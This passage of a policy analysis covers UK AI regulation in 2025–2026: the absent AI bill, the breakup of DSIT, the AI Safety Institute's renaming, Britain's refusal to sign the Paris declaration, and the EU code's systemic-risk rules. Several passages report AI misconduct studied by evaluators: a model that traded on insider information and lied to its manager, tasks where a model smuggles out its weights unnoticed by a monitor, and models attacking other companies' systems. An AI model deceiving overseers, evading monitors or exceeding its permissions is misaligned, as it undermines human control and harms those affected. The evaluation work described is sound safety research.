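Existing regulators also have limited capacity. The equality commission, the data protection authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the same committee that technology was changing faster than traditional regulation. According to Holmes, the equality commission's budget had been frozen for more than a decade. Lewis Silkin considered the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where regulators coordinate their work on AI, particularly important, but it is voluntary and dates from 2020.

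The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, argues that waiting has its own drawbacks. Its director, Gaia Marcus, warned that "wait and see" leaves the state chasing one problem after another. The institute found the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", and 89 percent of those it polled supported an independent regulator. That should worry ministers, because Narayan said in PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan* that the government's AI policy depended on its ability to "win the argument" with the public.

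Critics agreed that Labour had broken a promise, but they wanted different laws. Holmes wanted an economy-wide AI law based on principles and outcomes. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published in December 2025, a Labour parliamentarian argued for prohibiting the pursuit of AI that surpasses human intelligence, with AISI as a possible regulator. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed a call simply to deliver the binding rules Labour had promised for the most powerful systems.

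Holmes's law would bring Britain closer to the EU's general approach. A law limited to the most powerful models would resemble the AI Act's rules on systemic risk but leave everyday uses to existing regulators. A ban on superintelligence would go further than the AI Act, which does not prohibit it.

### Three explanations for the missing bill

**Fear of losing investment** fits the government's priorities best. AI added an estimated £11.8 billion to the British economy in 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The minister presenting the government's copyright reforms said the AI sector was growing 23 times faster than the rest of the economy, Muvija M reported for Reuters. Nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were also considering a move abroad, according to the May 2026 briefing notes. If the government believes these figures, it has an obvious reason to hesitate before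 regulating.

The relocation figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Ministers used it to argue for sandboxes, not to explain the lack of an AI bill. It combines complaints about complex regulation with complaints about a shortage of capital, and it covers moves that were only being considered. The promised law would also have left nearly all start-ups unaffected, because it was meant for a handful of companies.

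Those few companies are nevertheless the ones ministers most want to attract. In the foreword to the action plan, Kyle promised to work closely with the world's leading AI companies. If ministers held back from regulating to keep the companies' goodwill, that would be regulatory competition, and it would tend to keep Britain away from the EU's model. Some in business reject the assumption that rules deter investment. Holmes quotes Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, an association of company leaders, as saying that "effective governance isn't a brake pedal".

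Alignment with Washington is plausible but harder to establish. In *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* (Reuters, August 2026), Sandle wrote that Britain's light-touch approach placed it closer to the United States than to the EU. That describes Britain's position but doesn't show that American pressure caused it.

Britain's dependence on foreign technology is a stronger argument for this explanation. A few companies in the United States and China develop the most advanced AI, and it is unclear whether, or on what terms, Britain will have access to it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in July. Ministers might reasonably avoid annoying an American government that could influence that access.

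Donald Trump's victory in the US presidential election in November 2024 may have contributed to the missed date at the end of that year, but it cannot explain why the King's Speech was already so vague in July. By the summer of 2026 Trump was saying that his administration was "looking at controls" on AI, which made American opposition a less convincing reason for Britain to do nothing.

**The copyright dispute** could have left ministers with too little time and political capital for a safety bill. AI developers want to train models on books, music and journalism, whose creators want control and payment. According to Mondaq, the dispute dominated the final stage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, when the two Houses sent the text back and forth. The issue was already delicate in January 2025, when the copyright-cleared media collection was one of the two recommendations that ministers treated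 with caution. Ministers may well have feared that any new AI bill would give peers another chance to add copyright amendments.

However, the data bill became law in 2025, and the King's Speech of May 2026 still left AI out. A general shortage of parliamentary time is not a good explanation either. The briefing notes list 37 bills and draft bills, including a levy on overnight visitors and a draft ban on ticket touts, so the government had room for a bill about a handful of AI companies if it wanted one enough.

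The LabourList article blamed "competing priorities", which fits all three explanations. Growth is probably the most important, since it shaped both the 2025 action plan and the 2026 legislative programme. Copyright may have added to the delay in 2025. The case for Washington's influence rests mainly on Britain's dependence on American companies, which gives ministers a motive but does not show that they acted on it.

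### Burnham breaks up the technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, the date Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) gives for his first speech in office. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) the same day. It had existed only since 2023 and had been responsible for AISI.

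The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, explains where the work went:

- The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, took over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector.
- A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would include an AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI.
- The culture department took on online safety and disinformation.
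- The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade became responsible for linking science and technology to business.

AISI moved closer to the prime minister without gaining any legal powers. Burnham also separated frontier model testing from online harms. The two had shared a department and a junior minister, but testing now belonged to the centre of government and online harms to the culture department. That could make it harder for Britain to treat catastrophic and everyday risks together, although officials can still cooperate across departments.

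Growth remained a goal of AI policy after the change of leader. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists Burnham's own priorities as the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. But according to the fact sheet, the AI Taskforce's job is to drive AI strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for growth, prosperity and public services.

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, and Patrick Vallance, the science minister, left the government. Narayan stayed and would work across the business department and the Cabinet Office, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*. He now attended Cabinet but was not a full member.

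Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* calls these steps contradictory, because Burnham had given AI its highest position in government while abolishing the ministry meant to deliver the policy. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, and Clifford, who wrote the action plan, were among the critics. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that DSIT had been a rare example of a well-planned new department because it brought related policies together.

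Narayan discussed regulation in an interview that Reuters published on 3 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other companies' systems. He said that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything comparable. He said his priority was to protect the public, and that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". If circumstances changed and regulation seemed likely to help, he said, "of course, we will look at it".

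This commitment was weaker than the one in Labour's manifesto and close to the Conservative position of February 2024, when ministers also expected to legislate only once they were convinced of the need. In the meantime, AISI's access to models still depended on agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, and a company that withheld its next model from it would not break any British AI law.

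## What did renaming the AI Safety Institute change?

AISI was renamed more than a year before Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change. That was largely true of its research on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which continued or grew, but not of its research on discrimination, the part of its original remit closest to the concerns behind the EU's AI Act.

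### What Kyle announced

Ministers wanted the new name to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the UK government's press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Their examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

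AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team would study, among other things, how offenders use AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said AISI and the laboratory would assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning knowledge that can help make either a medicine or a weapon. He also told AISI to test models from any country, whether their makers keep them closed or let anyone download them. This was partly old policy, since the institute's founding paper already covered openly released models.

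The most disputed statement in the press release was that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that his department was dealing with bias through two other programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge helps develop ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely. Kyle did not describe either as a way to test frontier models for bias before release.

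On the same day, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He was presenting the exclusion of bias as AISI's existing practice, whereas the press release had presented it as part of a change that would make the institute's focus "clearer than ever".

Ministers also gave loss of control less prominence than the other dangers. The examples in the press release did not include it, so someone who read only the release could think AISI would now study just malicious users. But in Munich, after rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", Kyle said losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and governments had to avoid it "at all costs". In the letter and the written statement, he repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by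 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that the models themselves might become a source of danger.

### What does "security" mean here?

The UK government gave working definitions of AI safety and AI security in the institute's 2023 founding paper. It defined safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. These harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect anyone from one person to the whole world. It defined security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them.

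Under the 2023 definition of security, an AI Security Institute would mainly help companies protect their models from hackers. Kyle meant something closer to national security and public protection. His meaning covers pathogens, fraud and a model that escapes human control, but it does not easily cover a model that gives worse advice to poorer teenagers, which would clearly have counted as a problem under the old definition of safety. The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's stated purpose, even if its researchers' work stayed the same.

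### AISI's work on bias

When Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute did some of this work. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment on whether a large language model gives different career advice depending on a person's class and sex. Its researchers wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers, with hobbies, personalities and favourite subjects, and had the model act as the user's friend. They changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs and kept the rest of the profile the same.

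For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time and a historian 4 percent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13 percent of the time and historian 74 percent. The researchers tested career advice because bias in it could affect what a person later earns. They also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some of these models produced images of people with mostly non-white faces.

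The EU had the same kind of harm in mind when it put recruitment software in its high-risk tier. But the institute's interest in it was already fading. In the same paper, the researchers said they would build on the bias study by concentrating on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. Three months later, in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported tests in four areas, none of them about society: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. In its first-anniversary review in November 2024, the institute again included "impacts on society" among its tests but did not mention bias.

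Kyle therefore ended a line of research that had produced some striking results but had remained small. His decision still turned a gradual shift away from it into official policy. A researcher who wanted to repeat the careers experiment on a newer model would now have to explain why it belonged at AISI.

### What continued and what grew

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) discussed in May 2025, is the best guide to the institute's work after the renaming. It covers six areas of risk, none of them about discrimination or privacy, and further programmes on technical solutions. The table compares it with the institute's plans and publications before February 2025.

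| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Part of the misuse workstream | Dual-use science | Continued under another name |
| Cyberattacks | Part of the misuse workstream | Cyber misuse | Continued |
| Safeguards | Own workstream | Safeguard analysis | Continued |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, control and alignment | Grew |
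| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of societal impacts | Human influence | Continued under another name |
| Wider effects on society | Part of societal impacts | Societal resilience | Grew |
| Fraud and other crime | Mostly cybercrime | Criminal misuse | New team |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Not on the agenda | Ended |

The new name did little to restrict the institute's scientists, as the topic of loss of control shows. At the Bletchley summit, the institute had presented a demonstration by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70 percent of the time and often lied to its manager about it.

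By the time of the 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built 50 tasks to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out its own or another model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. AISI also had programmes on control (limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it has harmful aims) and alignment (building systems without such aims). It wrote that there were "no known reliable methods" for stopping sufficiently capable systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm. Few statements by a British public body have been closer to the catastrophe framing of 2023.

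Work on **persuasion** moved to a team on human influence. The team studies deliberate manipulation, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a "detective" chats with another player, who may be lying, to work out that player's gender. Researchers use the game to measure how well a model deceives people and reads their intentions. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published the team's work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

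The team also planned to examine whether people who ask a model for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. AISI had also studied career advice in its 2024 bias experiment, but it now asked whether the advice was good for users in general rather than whether richer and poorer users got the same advice.

Social effects are the hardest part of the agenda to fit under the word "security". The societal resilience team studies overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that affect health, markets destabilised by interacting AI agents, and labour market changes that could threaten the economy. This work did not result from the renaming. AISI described it as a new activity for 2025, but Donelan had been due to announce a programme on societal resilience at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

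Work on crime was the clearest addition. The new team wrote requests for technical help with various offences, including how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. It put them to a range of models and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that these tests covered only single text questions and measured whether a model would comply. They did not measure whether its help would make a criminal more successful. The agenda still described child sexual abuse material, which Kyle had emphasised in Munich, only as an "emerging area we are exploring". The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised for staff to study criminal misuse more widely.

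The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) main publication of 2025 followed the same pattern. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a review of two years of testing. Major topics included cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. AISI found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023.

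AISI says that it cannot publish all its methods and aims because some are sensitive, which would explain why its public agenda deliberately leaves out detail on biological weapons. Sensitivity is a poor explanation for leaving out bias, though, since the institute had discussed that topic openly in 2024.

### Grants, staff and budget

Two grant programmes give a rough idea of the priorities of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2025 it launched a £5 million Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 per project, for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants and total funding of £27 million, some of it from partners, for the much larger Alignment Project. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asks applicants how to design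 AI systems that do not attempt actions threatening "our collective security", which describes alignment research in the language of the institute's new name.

The institute also grew. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and, after becoming the AI Security Institute, reported more than 100 technical staff. It had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary and, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, more than 30 by the end of 2025. Much of this growth would probably have happened under the old name, since Hogarth's team was already expanding quickly.

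The renaming did not bring a bigger budget. DSIT (2025), the technology department, planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a cut of about 9 percent before inflation. It described the later sums as enough to "maintain current operations". A large increase came only in October 2026, when ministers promised an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), half of what DSIT had planned to spend on AISI over the four years from 2026/27. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the money with security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models in the preceding months. Those incidents are a much more likely cause than the name change 20 months earlier.

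AISI also gained no legal powers. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute had welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing, calling this a "critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. Kyle did not mention the plan in his speech, letter or written statement. He assured his audience in Munich that AISI's tests were not a "barrier to market access".

### Too close to defence?

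The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Khlaaf (2025) argued that such use could endanger national security, because frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but she worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would pass the models as safe before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

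Kyle had described the laboratory's role as assessing what frontier models can do, which is different from approving them for military use. That distinction addresses only part of Khlaaf's objection, because a minister or company could still cite an AISI test as reassurance, even though AISI does not certify models.

Her point about industry is harder to dismiss. In the same press release as the renaming, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services and help the economy grow. Another government unit negotiated the agreement, but the government was still seeking help with growth from a company whose models AISI tested for dangers.

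### Was the name chosen for Washington?

Some observers thought that Kyle had an American audience in mind. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) called the renaming a "significant departure" from the institute's original mandate and described it as part of a wider British move towards American AI policy. A few days before the renaming, the US vice president, JD Vance, had attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe in a speech at the Paris AI summit. In his own speech in Munich, Kyle praised American companies, which he said had taken the lead on security risks.

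Kyle's mention of free speech is probably the best evidence for this reading. Free speech was not one of the institute's four evaluation areas in 2023, although its work on disinformation could have touched on it. Kyle was ruling out something AISI had never set out to do, which makes more sense if he wanted to reassure people who suspected it of policing opinions. Such suspicions were common among Trump's supporters, but Kyle may also have been thinking of critics at home. None of this shows that anyone in Washington asked for the change.

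Kyle gave domestic reasons for the change, saying that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do and that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. This fits the priority Labour had given to growth in its action plan a month earlier.

Responding to the idea of a new direction, Hogarth said the institute had focused on security "from the start". Good evidence supports this. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said that bias and misinformation were best dealt with through other processes, at home and abroad. By May 2024 the institute's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

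But Hogarth's reply explains only why the word "security" suited most of AISI's work. The institute had given security priority for 15 months while also studying bias, so it could have changed its name and continued that research.

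## Why did Britain refuse to sign the Paris summit declaration?

Britain refused to sign the joint declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris three days before Kyle announced the institute's new name. France and India chaired the summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The EU and all its member states signed the declaration, but the United States did not. British ministers said the text was unclear about global governance and did not address hard questions about national security. Many observers suspected that British ministers were following the United States.

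### What the signatories agreed

The French president's office released the text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on the summit's second day. The signatories set themselves six priorities:

- make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
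- help innovation thrive and avoid market concentration;
- encourage uses of AI that benefit workers and labour markets;
- make AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthen international cooperation on governance.

The signatories also said that nine countries, including Kenya, Germany and India, had founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

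One short paragraph of the declaration is devoted to safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity" (problems such as disinformation). They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The declaration's restriction to civil uses of AI, set out in a footnote, doesn't explain the omission, because the same footnote says earlier summits had taken the same approach, and the governments at Bletchley had still warned of catastrophic harm.

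Counts of the signatories vary because the Élysée's list of 73 entries mixes countries with organisations and includes Estonia twice. With Estonia counted once, the list has 57 countries, 30 of them outside the EU, including China, India, Japan, Canada, Brazil and Nigeria. The organisations include the United Nations, the African Union's commission and the AI company Hugging Face.

### The British reasons

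According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government said it agreed with much of the declaration. It objected that the text did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

Downing Street said the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The minister responsible for AI was even vaguer, saying there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025).

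Members of the House of Lords tried over the next five months to find out which areas. In February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, was asked whether the government would suggest amendments. He repeated the two complaints and proposed none, according to Westminster Brief. In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked him which words Britain had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to *AI* (2025) in Hansard, the official parliamentary record. On 7 July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, raised the refusal again during a question about AI and the news media, and another minister promised a letter, according to Westminster Brief.

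In that letter, dated 24 July, the minister for gambling and heritage (Twycross, 2025) repeated the two complaints from February in nearly the same words. She added that the government still intended to bring forward AI legislation, which had to fit "within a broader global approach to AI security". She did not identify any sentence that Britain objected to or wanted to add.

On the day Britain refused to sign, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Ministers could have replied that they objected to what the text left out. That would be a fair answer on national security, which the declaration barely touched on.

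The complaint about governance also has some basis. In a draft circulated on 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the governments claimed to have "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the final text they only took note of discussions in international forums. Some of the declaration's supporters wanted more detail too. Italy voted for EU endorsement but reserved its position on the public interest platform because it had too little information, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the mention of information integrity but warned in its *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* that the signatories had not committed to concrete measures.

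Britain had signed its own Bletchley Declaration even though that was also vague and created no duties. A lack of practical clarity is therefore a weak reason for refusal by itself, and the complaint about security must explain most of the decision.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said the refusal could undercut Britain's "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also called for bolder action against AI-generated misinformation, a problem he said ministers were largely leaving to technology companies. Signing would not have obliged ministers to act on misinformation. The loss of credibility is a more serious charge, because Britain had started the summits and then refused to endorse the result of one.

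### What did Britain sign in Paris?

Twycross pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. She did not name them, but two texts fit her description.

France and two UN agencies led the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which brings together companies, governments and international organisations that want to reduce AI's environmental impact. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain, but not the United States, among the coalition's ten supporting governments.

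Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The paper explains how attackers can corrupt a model's training data, extract confidential information from the model or feed it inputs that make it misbehave. Agencies from 12 other EU countries, Canada, India, Norway, Singapore and South Korea also signed, but no American agency did.

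The cybersecurity paper is mostly about attacks *on* AI systems. It mentions that criminals can use AI to improve their own attacks, but leaves detailed treatment to other work. It therefore uses "security" in the AI Safety Institute's narrow sense of 2023, not in Kyle's wider one. Signing it did not give Britain the answers on national security that it had found missing from the declaration.

*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a newsletter article, reports that Britain signed none of three statements from the summit: the main declaration, a statement on work and one on military AI. This does not contradict the account above, which concerns different texts.

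Britain's absence from the statement on work probably means little. The statement appears to be the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), which over 70 employers signed, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The military statement is more relevant, because it called for restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and for human oversight in war. Only 26 countries agreed to it, which means that many governments that signed the main declaration did not agree to this one.

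### Did Britain want a tougher text?

Britain may have refused because it wanted to protect the agenda it had set at Bletchley. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggest this in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. They write that the refusal, together with Britain's continued spending on AISI, "can be interpreted as willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy".

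Britain had good reason to think the Bletchley summit's legacy needed defending. The Paris organisers hung banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction" in the main hall. They also sidelined the *International AI Safety Report* and gave companies no slot in the main programme to present the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described a leaked version of the declaration as "vague" and said it made only a passing reference to Bletchley's aims.

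Kyle's warning in Munich three days later about loss of control fits this account well. But Downing Street also complained about "opportunity", which has little to do with Bletchley. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal for commercial reasons. Its chief executive told the BBC that environmental responsibility had to be balanced against the industry's growing need for energy.

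Britain's record on military AI is another difficulty. At UN talks on autonomous weapons, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared that draft rules were ready for formal negotiation. Britain did not join them, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A government that wanted firmer international texts on every security question would probably have done so. But such rules would restrict Britain's own armed forces, and ministers could oppose them and still want stronger action to stop terrorists from using AI.

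### Or did it follow the United States?

The other explanation is that Britain wanted to avoid a public split with Donald Trump's new administration. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* treated the two refusals together before the British government had explained its own. As late as January, a UK government letter had said that Britain would play "a key role" in Paris. Trump was also imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would hit British exporters, so the government had a strong motive to stay on good terms with him. UKAI's chief executive said he was glad to keep opportunities to work with American partners.

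A Downing Street spokesman denied a connection, saying "This isn't about the US," according to LBC. Downing Street would be expected to deny a connection whether or not there was one, so the denial doesn't settle the question.

The two governments' objections are better evidence, and they differed a good deal. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that Vance attacked excessive regulation, ideological bias and censorship, and warned against technology from authoritarian states. The Americans feared government overreach, whereas the British complained that the declaration said too little. According to a Times report cited in Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, Washington had also demanded that the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text refers to the environment and the UN but not to existential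 risk. If the report is right, the United States may have helped to weaken the declaration on the subject that Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit.

Britain's refusal could still have depended on the American one, even if the two governments had different objections. British ministers might have disliked the text for their own reasons but signed it to avoid offending France if the Americans had signed.

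### What each explanation predicts

Britain may have refused to sign because the declaration contained little on security, or because the United States refused. Both conditions were present in Paris, so the summit can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. A case with only one of the conditions would distinguish them.

| A later text | If Britain wants firmer security | If Britain follows the United States |
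|---|---|---|
| Strong on security, US signs | Britain signs | Britain signs |
| Strong on security, US does not sign | Britain signs | Britain does not sign |
| Weak on security, US signs | Britain does not sign | Britain signs |
| Weak on security, US does not sign | Britain does not sign | Britain does not sign |

The two middle rows are the useful ones. The cybersecurity paper comes closest to the second row, and Britain's decision to sign it supports the first explanation. Britain's support for the sustainability coalition also counts against the idea that London simply copied Washington, particularly as sustainability was reportedly one of the American objections. But neither text got nearly as much attention as the leaders' declaration, so Britain could sign both without embarrassing Vance. The two signatures therefore rule out only a strict version of the second explanation, in which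 Britain never signs without the United States.

The military statement suggests the opposite, since both countries declined to sign a text on a security question. But it is a poor test because Britain had its own forces to consider. The Call for Control of 2026, which Britain also did not sign, is a later test.

The evidence from 2025 suggests that both explanations are probably partly right. Ministers' dislike of the text was consistent with what they said and did about AISI that week. The American refusal made it much easier to act on that dislike, and Britain probably would not have refused to sign a French summit declaration alone.

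### Why this was not a simple split with the EU

Britain and the EU both signed the Bletchley declaration, but only the EU signed the Paris one. This is weak evidence that their framing of AI risk diverged, because the Paris declaration is a poor guide to how the EU framed it.

France and India ran the summit, and their text drew heavily on United Nations development goals. It gave much more prominence to accessible AI, help for poorer countries and the sharing of benefits than to the high-risk systems of the AI Act. The declaration mentions the EU's own work once, in a long list of international initiatives. According to the Council of the EU, the member states had voted unanimously by 6 February to let the Commission endorse the declaration. But they treated it as non-binding, and it was a compromise meant to suit China, Kenya and the Vatican as well.

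The EU endorsed the declaration, which had almost nothing on catastrophic risk, while preparing detailed safety duties for companies whose models might cause a catastrophe. Experts were drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and Campos and Touzet wrote for RUSI that the first drafts contained "promising advances" in managing the risks of frontier AI.

The EU's political message was also moving towards growth, as Britain's had a month earlier with the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, Hallam reported, and announced a €200 billion investment fund. Soon afterwards the Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. On the day of the refusal, Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration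 at international summit* (2025) already described second thoughts in Europe about strict regulation.

Campos and Touzet saw potential for Britain and the EU to form an "AI risk management bloc", built on the EU's draft code and Britain's refusal to sign a weak declaration.

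## What does the EU code of practice count as systemic risk, and what must developers do?

The draft code that Campos and Touzet praised after the Paris summit became final on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all signatories that provide general-purpose AI models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that these companies must always assess: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters removed it in the third.

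The code is voluntary, but developers must still meet the legal duties behind it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for these models.

### The legal definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
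- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model to the companies that build products on it.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as these models improve, and a model that meets it this year may no longer meet it in two years.

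The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so a model that discriminates could in principle pose one. But even crude programs can discriminate, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. That is easier to argue about guiding a beginner through making a pathogen, because weak models cannot do it. Much of the later dispute over the code was about how strictly to read the word "specific".

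### Which models fall under the rules?

A definition based on the most advanced models is difficult to apply on any particular day, so legislators added a number. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page of its online guide to the Act, explains that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Researchers usually estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

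training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) would take an estimated 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

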